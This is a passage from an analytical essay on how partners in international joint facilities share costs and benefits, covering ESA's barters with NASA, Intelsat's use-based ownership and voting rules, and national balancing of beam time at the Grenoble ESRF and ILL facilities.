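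The amendment also settled a debt from another exchange. ESA had offered two cupolas, which are windowed observation domes, in return for Shuttle transport for five experiments. NASA cancelled the second dome before the parties signed but left its own obligations unchanged, so it was providing services worth two domes in return for one. In 2002 NASA dropped its claim for the difference. The agencies could settle accounts this way because they had several exchanges running at once. A member with only one thing to trade would find it much harder to adjust to a change.

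In *No Exchange of Funds*, a September 1999 ESA article, Veldhuyzen and Grifoni reported that the barters had brought European industry more than 300 million euros of additional high-technology work. ESA had also fixed its launch terms in advance and avoided sending its members' money to countries outside the agency. The clearest saving came from exchanging European computers for a Russian docking system. ESA already had most of the computer design, and developing its own docking system would have cost considerably more than the computers did.

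The 300 million measures work that European taxpayers paid for, so it can't be read as a profit. Veldhuyzen and Grifoni wrote that a final balance would have to wait until the projects were complete. The price of the launch was fixed at two nodes, but ESA did not know what the nodes would cost, and NASA's requests pushed that cost up. Still, ESA acknowledged that it could not otherwise have obtained a Shuttle launch. The value it could have got from a laboratory on the station by going alone was close to nothing, so even a fairly expensive barter was worth having.

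### Paying with spacecraft

Once Columbus was in operation, ESA owed 8.3 per cent of the common costs each year. It first paid this share in kind with the Automated Transfer Vehicle, an uncrewed cargo ship. According to Boullé (2014), in *Reproducibility*, five flights covered ESA's obligations up to 2017. The two agencies recorded this barter in a joint accounting document, which Boullé describes as mathematically precise. Cargo suits such accounts well because both agencies can measure its mass.

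To cover its remaining station costs for 2017 to 2020, ESA offered NASA a service module for Orion, the capsule in which NASA planned to send astronauts beyond Earth orbit. The module provides propulsion, electricity and temperature control. In return, NASA credited ESA with those costs and added one flight for a European astronaut. The arrangement later grew so that the first three modules went towards station costs, according to *NASA Convening Artemis International Partners Next Week*, and the agencies dealt with a second set of three separately.

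Under the Orion deal, ESA undertook to provide the designs, licences and supplier offers that would help NASA make further service modules in the United States. Nobody could say what this commitment was worth, because it was impossible to know how often NASA would use the option, if at all. The arrangement didn't define when ESA would have met the commitment, or how much credit ESA would lose if it fell short. ESA also accepted the financial risk of any mission problem that its hardware caused.

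Boullé attributes these concessions to ESA's debt. ESA owed NASA a share of the station's costs and wanted to avoid paying in cash, so it had to make the barter especially attractive. The barter gave NASA a way to manage without ESA later. Drafters should be wary of this sort of payment, since a member may give up the skill that made it worth having as a partner. They should also limit the creditor's power to refuse goods, for example by having members agree in advance on a list that the facility must accept and a method for valuing each item.

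### The deal of January 2026

By 2025 ESA again needed a way to cover its share of the station's costs. In October it invited bids for a flight to deliver 4,900 to 5,000 kilograms of cargo by the end of 2028, European Spaceflight's *ESA to Procure ISS Cargo Service to Meet Common Cost Obligations* reported. This one delivery would have met ESA's obligations from 2026 until the station closes, or roughly a tonne per year. The competitive tender would also have set a price in euros for meeting those obligations.

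But no European spacecraft could carry that much, and the most likely winner was an American company, Northrop Grumman. ESA would have been sending money to the United States after all, although a European firm builds part of Northrop Grumman's cargo ship. ESA cancelled the call on 17 December. Three weeks later it announced a revised barter, described in European Spaceflight's *ESA Strikes New Deal with NASA for Its CSOC Commitments*. NASA reduced the amount of commercial transport it required and agreed to accept a planned European service that would carry cargo to the station and back. ESA's member states had already committed money to two demonstration flights, due by mid-2029, and to four more if these succeed.

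SpaceQ's *European Space Agency DG Aschbacher highlights 2026 milestones in annual address* (2026) quotes Daniel Neuenschwander, ESA's director of exploration, as calling the cancellation good news. It was good news for European industry, since the new terms let ESA barter a service that its members want to develop anyway. The timetable is the risk. According to European Spaceflight's *ESA Adjusts Scope of Phase 2 of its LEO Cargo Return Services*, a demonstration has to fly in the second quarter of 2029 because no docking port will be free after that. This leaves hardly any room for the four later flights to reach the station.

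NASA also carries some of the risk. It will have provided several years of access before the European vehicles can deliver anything, and the partners' only sanction, a cut in future access, weakens as the station nears its end. The usual remedy is to require delivery in stages, but a new vehicle may provide nothing useful before its first flight.

Delays in settling the payment can affect a member's rights even while the agreement remains in force. ESA astronaut Raphaël Liégeois had expected to fly to the station in 2026, but in December 2025 ESA could no longer confirm a date and said only that he would fly before its ministers' meeting in late 2028. In European Spaceflight's *ESA Cancels Call to Procure Commercial Cargo Services to the ISS*, Neuenschwander links the delay to discussions about transport but says ESA has secured the funding to cover its obligations for the flight.

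### What 8.3 per cent yields

ESA has put its share of crew time at approximately 13 hours a week, or about 680 hours a year. Its 2025 briefing plans for 280 hours a year from 2025 to 2029. The briefing counts only "prime" crew time, so the two figures may not measure the same thing, and the difference doesn't prove that ESA received less than its share. The briefing doesn't give the total hours available to all the partners or the hours ESA's experiments used in past years. Both are needed to compare use with entitlement, so a new agreement should require the operator to publish them.

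A second difficulty is that some European research doesn't draw on ESA's share. ESA's (2026) overview of experiments for the εpsilon mission lists one project as joint research using NASA's crew time and another as joint research using Russia's. Good contacts with other partners' scientists can be as useful as a slightly larger share. ESA also divides its own allocation, with about 70 per cent going to research and other activities it sponsors and up to 30 per cent to projects from individual member states and companies.

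Astronaut flights need a different method because a seat cannot be divided. ESA builds up credit until it has enough for a long mission. If the credit grows by 8.3 per cent of each seat, ESA earns a flight for every twelve seats, or every three crews of four. With six-month missions, that is one flight every 18 months. NASA has started extending missions to eight months, which would lengthen the wait to two years without changing the percentage.

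Longer missions are part of a wider cut. According to the briefing, NASA was reducing its funding for research and operations on the station by at least half. It planned smaller crews, fewer cargo flights and half as much temperature-controlled storage. ESA had been counting on 3,000 kilograms of cargo for its experiments until the station closes. It worked out what it could still do under two less favourable assumptions:

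| | Crew time | Cargo | Share of planned research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan before the cuts | 280 hours a year | 3,000 kg | 100% |
| Baseline scenario | about 600 hours | about 1,500 kg | about 60% |
| Minimum scenario | about 540 hours | about 650 kg | about 50% |

The hours in the two scenarios seem to cover the whole remaining period, as the cargo figures do. If so, ESA's hours would drop from 1,400 to 600. If its in-kind contribution stayed the same, it would be contributing 2.3 times as much per hour. The smaller transport requirement in the January deal may partly offset this. ESA's formal share remains 8.3 per cent throughout.

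A fixed percentage does not protect a member if the lead partner decides to run the facility less. A guaranteed minimum number of hours would, but the lead partner may not agree to one, because it would have to take those hours from its own allocation when money is short. A more modest clause would reduce what a member owes in proportion to the capacity it loses.

### When the lead partner changes its plans

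ESA acknowledged long ago that barter makes each side dependent on the other's programme. In 2002 NASA cancelled the X-38, a prototype crew return vehicle for which ESA was supplying hardware and engineers. This also ended the prospect of a larger barter involving the finished vehicle. A much larger case of this dependence followed in 2026.

ESA was building a living module, a refuelling module and communications equipment for Gateway, a station that NASA planned to place in orbit around the Moon. In return, three European astronauts would fly there. ESA had promised the first seat to a German and the others to French and Italian astronauts. On 24 March 2026, NASA announced that it would pause Gateway and build a base on the lunar surface instead. The Space Review's *After Gateway* reports that the European, Japanese and Canadian agencies learned of this at the same time as the public. By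 then Europe's projects for Gateway had cost hundreds of millions of euros, according to Payload's *With Artemis changes Europe is left holding the bag*.

NASA said it would reuse suitable equipment and draw on its partners' commitments for the new base, as Deccan Chronicle's *NASA to Pause Orbital Lunar Station Project* (2026) reported. But the three seats were for flights to the orbital station, which no longer had a date. Josef Aschbacher, the head of ESA, said he would have to negotiate moving them to surface missions, according to Space War's *Europe to negotiate with NASA on lunar missions*. ESA decided to keep building most of the hardware while it studied other uses for it, as *ESA Details Next Steps for Agency’s Gateway Contributions* (2026) describes.

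The Orion barter held up better. SpaceNews reported in spring 2026 that ESA had contracts for six service modules and had delivered four. NASA couldn't fly the capsule without them. In June NASA chose the Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano as pilot of Artemis 3, the next Orion flight, making him the first European on an Artemis crew. Space Daily's *On June 9, 2026, NASA named Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano as pilot* (2026) reports that Aschbacher treated the seat as the start of a negotiation for a landing. By November ESA wanted to order more service modules to deepen its cooperation with the United States, according to Aviation Week's *Europe Plans More European Service Module Purchases*. A member is in a stronger position if its partner needs its contribution soon and can't easily replace it. NASA's option to produce the modules at home could weaken ESA's position later.

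ESA's members have drawn different conclusions. In June, Aschbacher called for greater European autonomy (Jones 2026, *ESA chief calls for greater European space autonomy*). Italy, whose astronaut was last in ESA's queue for Gateway, made its own arrangement, under which it will build a lunar habitat for about 5 billion dollars and send two astronauts to the Moon (Parsonson 2026, *Italy to Spend Over $5 Billion to Send Two Astronauts*). This may suit Italy and NASA, but it weakens ESA as a bargaining group and gives Germany and France a new reason to compare their gains with Italy's. American decisions have also freed up 260 million euros in three ESA exploration programmes, and on 15 December 2026 member states are due to discuss moving the money to new projects (Parsonson 2026, *ESA to Redirect €260M From Existing Programmes to Fund New Exploration Projects*).

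Drafters can limit the damage from such a change. In the 2012 Orion arrangement, ESA and NASA agreed that if either of them ended it early, NASA would still credit ESA in proportion to what ESA had delivered. Members can also define what they will receive in terms that still apply if plans change. ESA would have had far less to renegotiate if it had been promised three seats on any crewed flight to the Moon instead of three seats to Gateway.

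## How Intelsat tied ownership to use

Intelsat based each member's ownership share on its use, whereas a space station partner's percentage limits how much it can use. Members ordered as many satellite circuits as they needed, and once a year the organisation recalculated how much of the network each of them owned. Intelsat began in 1964 with fixed percentages based on a forecast, and a 1971 treaty introduced the yearly formula.

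### The bargain of 1964

The founders estimated how much of each country's long-distance telephone traffic satellites could carry in 1968 and converted the estimates into percentages called quotas. A member's quota set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 61.0 per cent for the United States, 8.4 for Britain, 6.1 each for France and West Germany, and 0.05 for Vatican City. Forethought gives the American figure as 60.1, but the listed quotas add up to 100 only with 61.0.

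Later members could together take at most 17 per cent, and the founders' quotas would all shrink in proportion to make room. The American quota could therefore fall from 61 per cent to a minimum of 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83), which guaranteed the United States a majority. The Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company that Congress had provided for in 1962, held the American quota and managed the system.

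Tying ownership to telephone traffic favored the country with the most telephones. Soviet officials objected to this when they met an American delegation in Geneva in June 1964. According to the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, they asked why the Americans gave so little weight to television. The Americans replied that the country that pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

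The allies had little choice. Forethought reports that European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised their technology was not good enough. The United States could have gone ahead alone, since COMSAT had raised 200 million dollars by selling shares, which was as much as the founders estimated the entire first system would cost. Washington needed its partners mostly for political reasons. It needed their agreement on radio frequencies, ground stations on their territory, and a venture that looked international while it competed with the Soviet Union for influence.

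In return for accepting an American majority, the allies got a say in the most important decisions. On fourteen matters, including budgets, charges and the type of satellite, a proposal needed the largest member's votes plus another 12.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5, so even with their support the United States needed at least 4 votes from Europe. The Europeans held 30.5 votes combined and could block a proposal by voting together. For some decisions about building the first system, however, the extra votes required fell from 12.5 to 8.5 after sixty days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay the first satellites by only two months if the other three sided with the United States.

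The allies also got a chance at contracts. If bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery, the managers were to spread the work roughly in line with the quotas. This offered little to countries whose industries could not yet make a comparable bid.

The most important concession was the promise to renegotiate. An American position paper from February 1964, in the State Department collection, noted that US bargaining power might well be at its peak while the country had a monopoly of the rockets and the technology. It predicted that Europeans would demand assurances about the final structure in return for letting COMSAT manage the interim one. The Europeans got a timetable under which the governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report, and the parties would aim to have new terms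 in force by January 1970.

But the interim terms stayed in force until they were replaced, so every month of delay extended the American majority. The United Nations Treaty Series dates the new terms to 12 February 1973, three years after the target. A drafter who offers or accepts an interim deal should add a consequence for delay, such as cutting the leading member's vote by a few points for each year the talks overrun.

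### The 1971 formula

By 1967 the Americans themselves were arguing that investment should follow actual use. They expected the fixed quotas to differ widely from actual traffic by 1969, because the forecasts had left out television, data and countries that satellites would connect for the first time. The other members agreed to the principle, and it became the basis of the treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), and of the accompanying Operating Agreement, which contains the financial rules. Governments signed the treaty, and each then either signed the Operating Agreement itself or chose a telephone company or postal ministry to do so.

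Intelsat based each member's investment share on its charges for use. Every 1 March, it added up the charges each member owed for the previous six months and divided the total by the number of days on which the member had owed anything. A member that owed 1.81 million dollars over 181 days had a daily figure of 10,000 dollars, as did a member whose ground station opened late and that owed 1 million dollars over 100 days. If the daily figures for all members added up to 250,000 dollars, each of these two had a share of 4 per cent. Intelsat ignored any use that had lasted less than ninety days, so brief or experimental traffic did not affect the shares.

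Because Intelsat measured use in money, its price list determined how many telephone circuits equalled one television channel, and the members did not have to argue about it. But changing the prices also changed the members' ownership shares, so they had to trust the people who set the charges.

No share could drop below 0.05 per cent, Vatican City's quota in 1964. In a network worth 400 million dollars, this minimum share cost 200,000 dollars, on which the member earned a return. The main obstacle for a poor country was the ground station, which cost about 4 million dollars in the late 1960s.

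Members didn't always have to invest as much as they used. A member whose share was about to rise could ask for a smaller increase or none. Intelsat granted the request only to the extent that other members volunteered to hold more. Suppose D's share is due to rise from 4 per cent to 5, but D asks to stay at 4. E, which held 12 per cent, and F, which held 6, offer to take the extra point. They divide it in proportion to their previous shares, so E takes 0.67 of a point and F takes 0.33. If members volunteer to take only half a point, D has to accept 4.5 per cent.

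These exchanges lasted until the next 1 March. D gave up votes along with the investment but kept all its circuits. This helped a state with growing traffic and a tight budget, and imposed only what the other members had agreed to. The exchanges could not help a member that wanted to reduce its investment below the previous year's level while its traffic held steady.

### Buying and selling at book value

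When shares changed, members whose share had risen paid those whose share had fallen, through Intelsat. Intelsat calculated the price from its accounts, taking the original cost of everything it owned and subtracting depreciation and its debts. For example, if its property had cost 700 million dollars, 250 million had been written off and it owed 50 million, the valuation was 400 million. A member that moved from 4 to 5 per cent then paid 4 million dollars, or 1 per cent of the valuation, and a member that moved from 5 to 4 per cent received the same amount.

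Using book value spared members from negotiating a price at every yearly adjustment, which would have been impractical with more than a hundred of them. Book value is also reasonably fair as long as the facility earns only a normal return on its capital, because a buyer then has no reason to pay more than the assets cost, less depreciation.

The adjustment becomes unfair when the network's real value differs from its value in the accounts. If an outside buyer would have paid 600 million for the same network, the member that gave up one point received 4 million for something worth 6 million. If a new type of cable had made half the satellites obsolete before the accountants wrote them off, the member taking on the extra point overpaid. In both cases the loser had no choice, because its traffic automatically determined the adjustment.

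### Charges, revenue and return on capital

The board set the uniform charges high enough to cover the running costs, repay the members' capital and reward them for supplying it. The revenue then went out in a fixed order:

1. operating, maintenance and administrative costs;
2. any working funds the board considered necessary;
3. repayment of capital to the members, equal to the yearly write-off of the assets;
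4. money owed to members that had left;
5. whatever remained, as compensation to the members for the use of their capital.

Suppose Intelsat had revenue of 150 million dollars and no former member had a claim. After 50 million for running costs, 5 million for working funds and 45 million for repayment of capital, 50 million was left, a return of 12.5 per cent on capital of 400 million. The board had to set its target return as close as possible to the cost of money on world markets, with an allowance for risk. If the target was 14 per cent, Intelsat owed its members 56 million and fell 6 million short. It added the shortfall to the valuation for the next adjustment, so a member that gave up one percentage point of its share received 4.06 million, which included its part of the missing return.

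Tying ownership to use has a less obvious effect, which is easiest to see in a formula. Let u be a member's share of use and s its investment share. R is total revenue and O is the amount spent on running costs and working funds. If only members use the network, a member pays uR in charges and gets back s(R − O) as an investor. Its net payment is

uR − s(R − O)

When s equals u, this comes to uO. The revenue has dropped out of the formula. Each member ends up paying its share of the running costs, however high the charges are, because an investor gets back exactly what it overpaid as a user. In the example, a heavy user with 40 per cent and a light user with 2 per cent would pay and receive these amounts, in millions of dollars:

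| | Heavy user | Light user |
|---|---|---|
| Charges paid | 60 | 3 |
| Received as an investor | 38 | 1.9 |
| Net payment | 22 | 1.1 |
| Net payment if all charges rise by a fifth | 22 | 1.1 |

The heavy user puts up 160 million of the capital and the light user 8 million. The heavy user cannot profit from this at the light user's expense, because raising charges would cost it as much as it gained. It earns roughly what it could have earned by lending the money elsewhere.

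Fixed quotas lack this protection. A member might own 61 per cent but account for only half the use. If charges rose enough to bring in another 30 million, it would pay 15 million more as a user and receive 18.3 million more as an investor, gaining 3.3 million at the other members' expense. The 1964 terms would therefore have given a majority owner a reason to favour high prices if its share of use fell below its quota. Under the 1971 terms, that reason disappeared at the next adjustment.

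The balance was not perfect. Shares depended on use over the previous six months, so until the following March a member whose use grew quickly was using capital that others had supplied. Members also gained from raising the charges paid by outsiders, which were income for all of them. Busy routes helped to pay for quiet ones, because every route had the same price even though a satellite full of transatlantic calls costs much less per call than one carrying a little traffic to scattered islands. Any member that gained at others' expense was usually a light user.

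### Votes

One way the members limited the link between investment and control was to count only part of a member's use towards its votes on the Board of Governors, the body that ran Intelsat. International traffic counted, as did domestic traffic that crossed the high seas, foreign territory or, with approval, an exceptional natural barrier. Other domestic traffic didn't count, so if it made up a quarter of a member's use, a 4 per cent investment share gave that member only 3 per cent of the votes. A large country therefore couldn't gain control over everyone's international service by moving its internal telephone network onto the satellites.

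The other limit was a cap on the share of votes any one governor could cast. The American delegation had proposed half, and the conference settled on 40 per cent. The excess was divided equally among the other governors, so the small ones gained more in proportion to their votes. If one governor on a board of 21 were entitled to 50 per cent, the 10 points above the cap would give each of the other twenty an extra half point. A governor with 12 per cent would rise to 12.5, a gain of about 4 per cent, while one with 1 per cent would rise to 1.5, a gain of 50 per cent.

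The board tried to decide unanimously. When it failed, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* allowed a proposal on a matter of substance to pass in either of two ways. At least four governors with two thirds of the votes could approve it, or all but three of the governors could approve it regardless of their share of the votes. A governor with 40 per cent of the votes could prevent approval by the first method alone, since the others had only 60 per cent. But on a board of 21, any 18 governors could still outvote it, so to be sure of blocking a proposal it needed three other governors to vote with it, however few votes they held.

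This is a better design than a plain 40 per cent cap with a two-thirds rule, which gives the largest member a permanent veto. The alternative route removed the veto when nearly all the other members disagreed, but still protected a large investor from a narrow majority of members with little money at stake.

Small members also had some control over total spending. Members' net capital and outstanding contracts could not exceed 500 million dollars, though the board could raise this limit by 10 per cent, to 550 million. Raising it further required a two-thirds vote in the Meeting of Signatories, where each member had one vote. Heavy users therefore needed light users' consent to spend more, even though heavy users would supply nearly all the new capital.

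### How the shares moved

The American share began at 61 per cent and could not fall below 50.6 per cent until 1973. With the formula in force, it dropped to about a quarter by the early 1980s and about a fifth by the late 1990s. Membership grew from the 19 countries on the 1964 list to more than 140. The American share fell because other countries' traffic grew faster, with many of them having carried none before, and not because American traffic shrank.

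If Intelsat's valuation had stayed at 400 million dollars, a fall in the United States' ownership share from 50.6 to 25 per cent would have brought it about 102 million from the other members. The United States lost influence over the network but got its capital back as its share fell. This is an advantage over renegotiating fixed shares, where a member that gives up part of its share usually gets nothing for it and therefore resists.

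COMSAT also had to give up management. The United States wanted it to stay on for the foreseeable future, but the treaty kept it as a contractor for only six years, until 1979, when the organisation's own director general took over. The allies had to bargain for this change because no calculation based on traffic could have produced it.

### Competition from outside

The 1964 founders wanted a single world system. By 1971 several members wanted the right to build others, and the treaty set out a procedure for doing so. A member planning a separate international system had to consult the Assembly of Parties, which considered whether the new system would interfere with Intelsat's signals, cause Intelsat significant economic harm or hinder direct links between members. The assembly had six months to respond, and its findings were only recommendations. For a domestic system, the board considered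 only technical compatibility. Satellites built solely for national security were exempt from the procedure.

According to Forethought, Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones such as Europe's Eutelsat and the Arab states' Arabsat in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. In 1964, going alone would have been worth almost nothing to Europe. Once Europe could launch its own satellites, going alone became worth more, so Intelsat had to offer Europe more to keep its traffic.

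The ownership formula made it more expensive for the other members when one of them moved traffic to a rival. If a member with 20 per cent of all use moves half of its traffic, total use falls by a tenth and the member's share drops to 10 out of 90, or 11.1 per cent. The others have to buy the difference of 8.9 percentage points, which costs them about 36 million dollars at a valuation of 400 million, even though the satellites now carry less traffic. Charges also have to rise by 11 per cent to bring in the same revenue, which gives other members a reason to leave.

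The formula works very well in a growing network, because the members that buy shares are the ones that want more circuits. If the network shrinks, the first members to leave withdraw their capital at full book value, and those who stay take on the empty capacity. A new agreement could require a member that moves its use elsewhere to keep its investment in place for several years, or could value idle equipment below book value.

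Uniform prices created another difficulty. If Intelsat charged 10 for each of 100 circuits, 70 across the Atlantic and 30 on routes with no alternative, a cable company could undercut it by offering Atlantic circuits at 6.

| Intelsat's response | Atlantic revenue | Other revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the price at 10 everywhere | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Cut the price to 6 everywhere | 420 | 180 | 600 |
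| Charge 6 on the Atlantic and 10 elsewhere | 420 | 300 | 720 |

A private company would choose the last response, but the treaty's equal-rate rule prevented Intelsat from doing so. It had to match its competitors' prices everywhere, even where it had no competition. Forethought explains that this kept prices in developing countries much lower than they would otherwise have been. Those countries had good reason to like the rule, but rich members could now buy the same service elsewhere, and for them Intelsat had become an expensive way to help poorer users.

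During the Cold War, the United States was willing to pay for that help because it wanted to win over developing countries. It lost much of that interest when the Cold War ended. In 2001 the members turned Intelsat into a private company, and their investment shares became ordinary shares. Ownership no longer changed with traffic, and owners could sell their shares at the market price. A small intergovernmental body remained to oversee the company's public-service commitments.

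Privatisation exposed the weakness of pricing shares at book value. A member whose ownership share had fallen just beforehand had to sell at that price and had no claim to anything a later buyer paid above it. Private investors bought the company in 2005, it went through bankruptcy between 2020 and 2022, and the Luxembourg operator SES completed its purchase for 3.1 billion dollars in July 2025. Any joint facility that might become worth far more than it cost needs a clause for this, such as one that gives recent sellers part of the price if the whole facility is sold within ten years.

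### Whether the formula prevented resentment

Intelsat had no lasting quarrel over percentages between 1973 and 2001, although its largest owner lost more than half its share. The formula tying ownership to measured use may not be the reason. Forethought notes that most decisions were also unanimous under the earlier interim terms, which had fixed quotas and an American majority.

Few of the complaints that the State Department recorded in 1964 were about percentages. Sweden and Austria reportedly refused to join a system if the American military would have half of it. French officials insisted that strong national interests were involved and that they could not treat satellites as only a telecommunications matter. Later in the decade, several European governments feared that American broadcasters would use the satellites to flood their countries with television. The members dealt with such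 worries in ways other than adjusting percentages. Militaries set up separate systems, the 1971 treaty ruled out specialised services for military purposes, and COMSAT had to hand over management.

Still, the formula probably prevented two grievances. Suppose the American quota had stayed at 50.6 per cent while American use fell to a quarter. At a valuation of 400 million dollars, the United States would have had about 102 million more invested in the network than its use required, and Congress might well have asked why it was financing other countries' telephone calls. The other members would have used three quarters of the circuits and owned less than half of them. Both sides would have had reason to reopen the agreement, which the yearly adjustment removed without requiring a vote.

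It is much less clear that the formula would have worked if American dominance had grown. During Intelsat's life, the formula always moved ownership away from the strongest member, which was what the allies wanted anyway. If American traffic had grown faster than everyone else's, it would have raised the American share each March and obliged the allies to sell. The allies would still have had fair prices and paid only their part of the running costs, but American ownership would have climbed towards two thirds or more. Their only protection would have been the 40 per cent cap on votes, which did not depend on use.

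If the leader's use of a technology is likely to keep growing, a drafter should therefore treat use-based shares and a cap on votes as solutions to different problems. Shares that follow use keep members from paying for one another's consumption. A cap on votes keeps the heaviest user from taking control, but members have to agree on it while the leader still needs their signatures. The Americans accepted a 40 per cent cap while their interim quota was still above half, because they had promised in 1964 to negotiate and by 1971 needed two thirds of the conference to settle the text.

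## How large science facilities share out beam time

Unlike Intelsat, whose network had room for all the circuits its members needed, the two large facilities in Grenoble can grant only about half the time scientists request. At the European Synchrotron (ESRF), users requested 27,456 eight-hour shifts in 2023 and got 14,223, according to ESRF's *Highlights 2023*. At the neutron source Institut Laue-Langevin (ILL), they requested 5,454 days for 2025 and got 2,718, according to ILL. Both facilities have experts rank the proposals, then adjust the outcome so that each member's scientists receive roughly the share of time the member pays for.

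ESRF has 44 beamlines, the stations around the ring where X-rays reach an experiment. They do different kinds of work, so a shift on one often cannot replace a shift on another, although both count equally in the national totals. Scientists use the instruments free of charge if they publish their results, usually after a period in which only they may see the data, so price does not limit demand.

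### From proposal to experiment

ESRF reviews proposals twice a year. ESRF's *Proposal Review* describes the procedure:

1. Outside experts sit on thirteen panels, each responsible for a group of beamlines. Every reviewer grades a proposal from 0 to 5.5, and the panel then agrees on a final grade and ranks the proposals.
2. ESRF's own scientists check that the instrument can do the experiment, and a safety group checks the risks.
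3. ESRF takes the balance between countries into account as an additional criterion.
4. Ten to twelve weeks after the deadline, the lead scientist learns the result. A successful team gets a number of shifts to use within six months to three years, depending on the type of proposal.
5. ESRF schedules the experiment and sends the team an invitation several weeks ahead.

Management makes the national correction after the panels have finished, through what ESRF's *BTAPs round 2020 II* calls "minor adjustments" to the ranking. The experts can therefore judge the science without keeping count of countries. However, ESRF gives only brief, general reasons, so a rejected team may never find out whether it was denied time because of its country's balance.

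ILL also has two rounds a year, and its panels meet about eight weeks after each deadline. *Chairperson's Duties* (Cicognani, 2025), a guide for those who chair the panels, says proposals are graded from 1 to 10. Proposals above 7 get time, those at 4 or below get none, and those in between compete for the remaining time. The panels rank this middle group separately for each instrument, so a grade that earns time on one instrument may not be enough on another. In 2025, users of the spectrometer D007 got 22 of the 95 days they asked for, while users of the neutron beam PF1B got all 56.

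Cicognani also tells the panels to give no more than about 70 per cent of the time to proposals graded above 7. The rest goes to the middle group, where small differences in grade decide which proposals get time. According to ILL's *Standard beamtime access*, management's adjustment for national balance typically affects 5 to 10 per cent of the allocated time. In 2025 that would have been 136 to 272 days.

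### Counting an experiment with several countries

Most teams include scientists from more than one country, so a facility needs a rule for deciding which country's time a team is using. NordForsk's *Evaluation of NORDSYNC and Nordic membership of the ESRF* (2012) describes the rule ESRF uses to calculate its usage figures. ESRF divides the shifts among countries in proportion to the affiliations of the proposers named on the application, so a Dane who works at a German institute counts as German.

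Suppose an experiment takes 12 shifts and has six proposers. Three work at the same Danish university, two at different German institutes and one in France. Then 6 shifts count towards Denmark's share of beam time, 4 towards Germany's and 2 towards France's.

Other methods give very different results. The Nordic countries share one membership of ESRF and divide the bill among themselves by counting institutions. By that method, the Danish university is one institution out of four, so Denmark's count drops to 3. ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile, normally counts a whole project against the region of its lead scientist.

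| Method | Denmark | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| By proposer | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| By institution | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| By lead scientist, if Danish | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Counting proposers is the easiest method to manipulate because teams can easily add names. Three more German names would cut Denmark's count from 6 shifts to 4 without changing the experiment. Counting by lead scientist is simple, but it encourages teams to choose a leader from a country with beam time to spare. Counting institutions makes padding harder but treats a large group and a single collaborator alike.

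The Nordic formula also excludes institutions from countries outside ESRF and divides their part of the shifts among the other participants. Experiments on beamlines that partners run themselves count at a quarter of their length, and industrial experiments don't count.

Members can check the totals and recalculate their own return under any method, using records that ESRF sends each delegation every June. The records list the previous year's proposals with the proposers' names and affiliations, the beamlines, and the shifts requested, allocated and delivered. ESRF leaves out confidential industrial work, and delegations agree not to pass the information on in ways that could harm the users.

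### What members pay and what they get

Brown, Seth and colleagues (2023), in *Impact evaluation of ESRF*, give the beam time of the four largest users between 2011 and 2021. Set beside the current budget shares that ESRF lists, the figures look close:

| | Budget share | Share of all contributions | Share of beam time | Time divided by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 27.5% | 25.8% | 24% | 0.93 |
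| Germany | 24% | 22.6% | 25% | 1.11 |
| Italy | 13.2% | 12.4% | 12% | 0.97 |
| United Kingdom | 10.5% | 9.9% | 9% | 0.91 |

The second column corrects for the contributions of six associate countries. The full members' budget shares already add up to 100 per cent, but the associates pay another 6.4 per cent and their scientists also use beam time. Without this correction, Britain's return would appear to be 0.86 instead of 0.91.

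The comparison is still rough, because it compares a decade of use with today's shares, which have changed. Russia joined with 6 per cent, and the Nordic share has risen from 4 to 5 per cent. The decade also included a 20-month shutdown for an upgrade and the pandemic, when Britain's share of all visits fell as low as 1.9 per cent. A ratio of 0.91 over that period is not evidence of unfair treatment.

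Brown and colleagues also note that British authors appear on 17 per cent of ESRF publications, and take this as a sign that Britain does better than others in producing high-quality research. But a paper with authors in four countries counts in full for each of them, while the shifts behind it count only in part for each. In 2021, 92 per cent of the British papers had a foreign partner, so much of the difference between Britain's shares of publications and shifts may come from how the two are counted.

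The ratio also doesn't measure what the time is worth. Britain has its own synchrotron, Diamond, but ESRF is better for very high-energy X-rays. In a survey of 152 British ESRF users, almost 70 per cent thought it unlikely that they could have done the same research by other means. These users had reason to praise ESRF, but their answers are still evidence of how well Britain could do without it, which matters more to the decision to stay than a percentage point or two of beam time.

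At ILL, beam time matches payment more closely. France, Germany and Britain own the facility in nearly equal parts, and these three "Associates" split 75 per cent of the operating costs equally, at 25 per cent each, according to UKRI's *UK extends support of international neutron research centre*. Britain has access to around 25 per cent of the beam time. The smaller members also receive time in line with their subscriptions, but they had only observers on the steering committee, as Europhysics News (1997) described it, and therefore less control than the owners.

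### The Nordic surplus

Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden joined ESRF in 1987 as a consortium called NORDSYNC. A full partner had to contribute at least 4 per cent, and the four governments wanted to pay less than the size of their economies would imply, so they pooled their membership and paid exactly 4 per cent. At CERN, where contributions follow the size of members' economies, the same four countries owe 8.1 per cent in 2026, according to CERN's published figures.

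From 2005 to 2010, scientists from a group of small contributors received between 5.2 and 6.4 per cent of ESRF's beam time each year, more than the group had paid for. Britain and Spain had also tended to get more than they paid for, while Germany and Italy got less. The small contributors gained at the expense of Germany and Italy because beam time depended on the strength of each country's users. The usual worry about allocating by merit is the opposite, that small members end up paying for the science of large ones.

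In 2004 the ESRF Council, made up of the members' delegates, adopted a correction under which scientific merit alone would decide 80 per cent of the beam time. For the other 20 per cent, an algorithm would combine the panels' grades with a preference for proposals from countries that had used less than their share. A member whose use exceeded its share by more than an eighth would also have to pay extra. For the Nordic countries, this meant paying extra if they used more than 4.5 per cent of the beam time.

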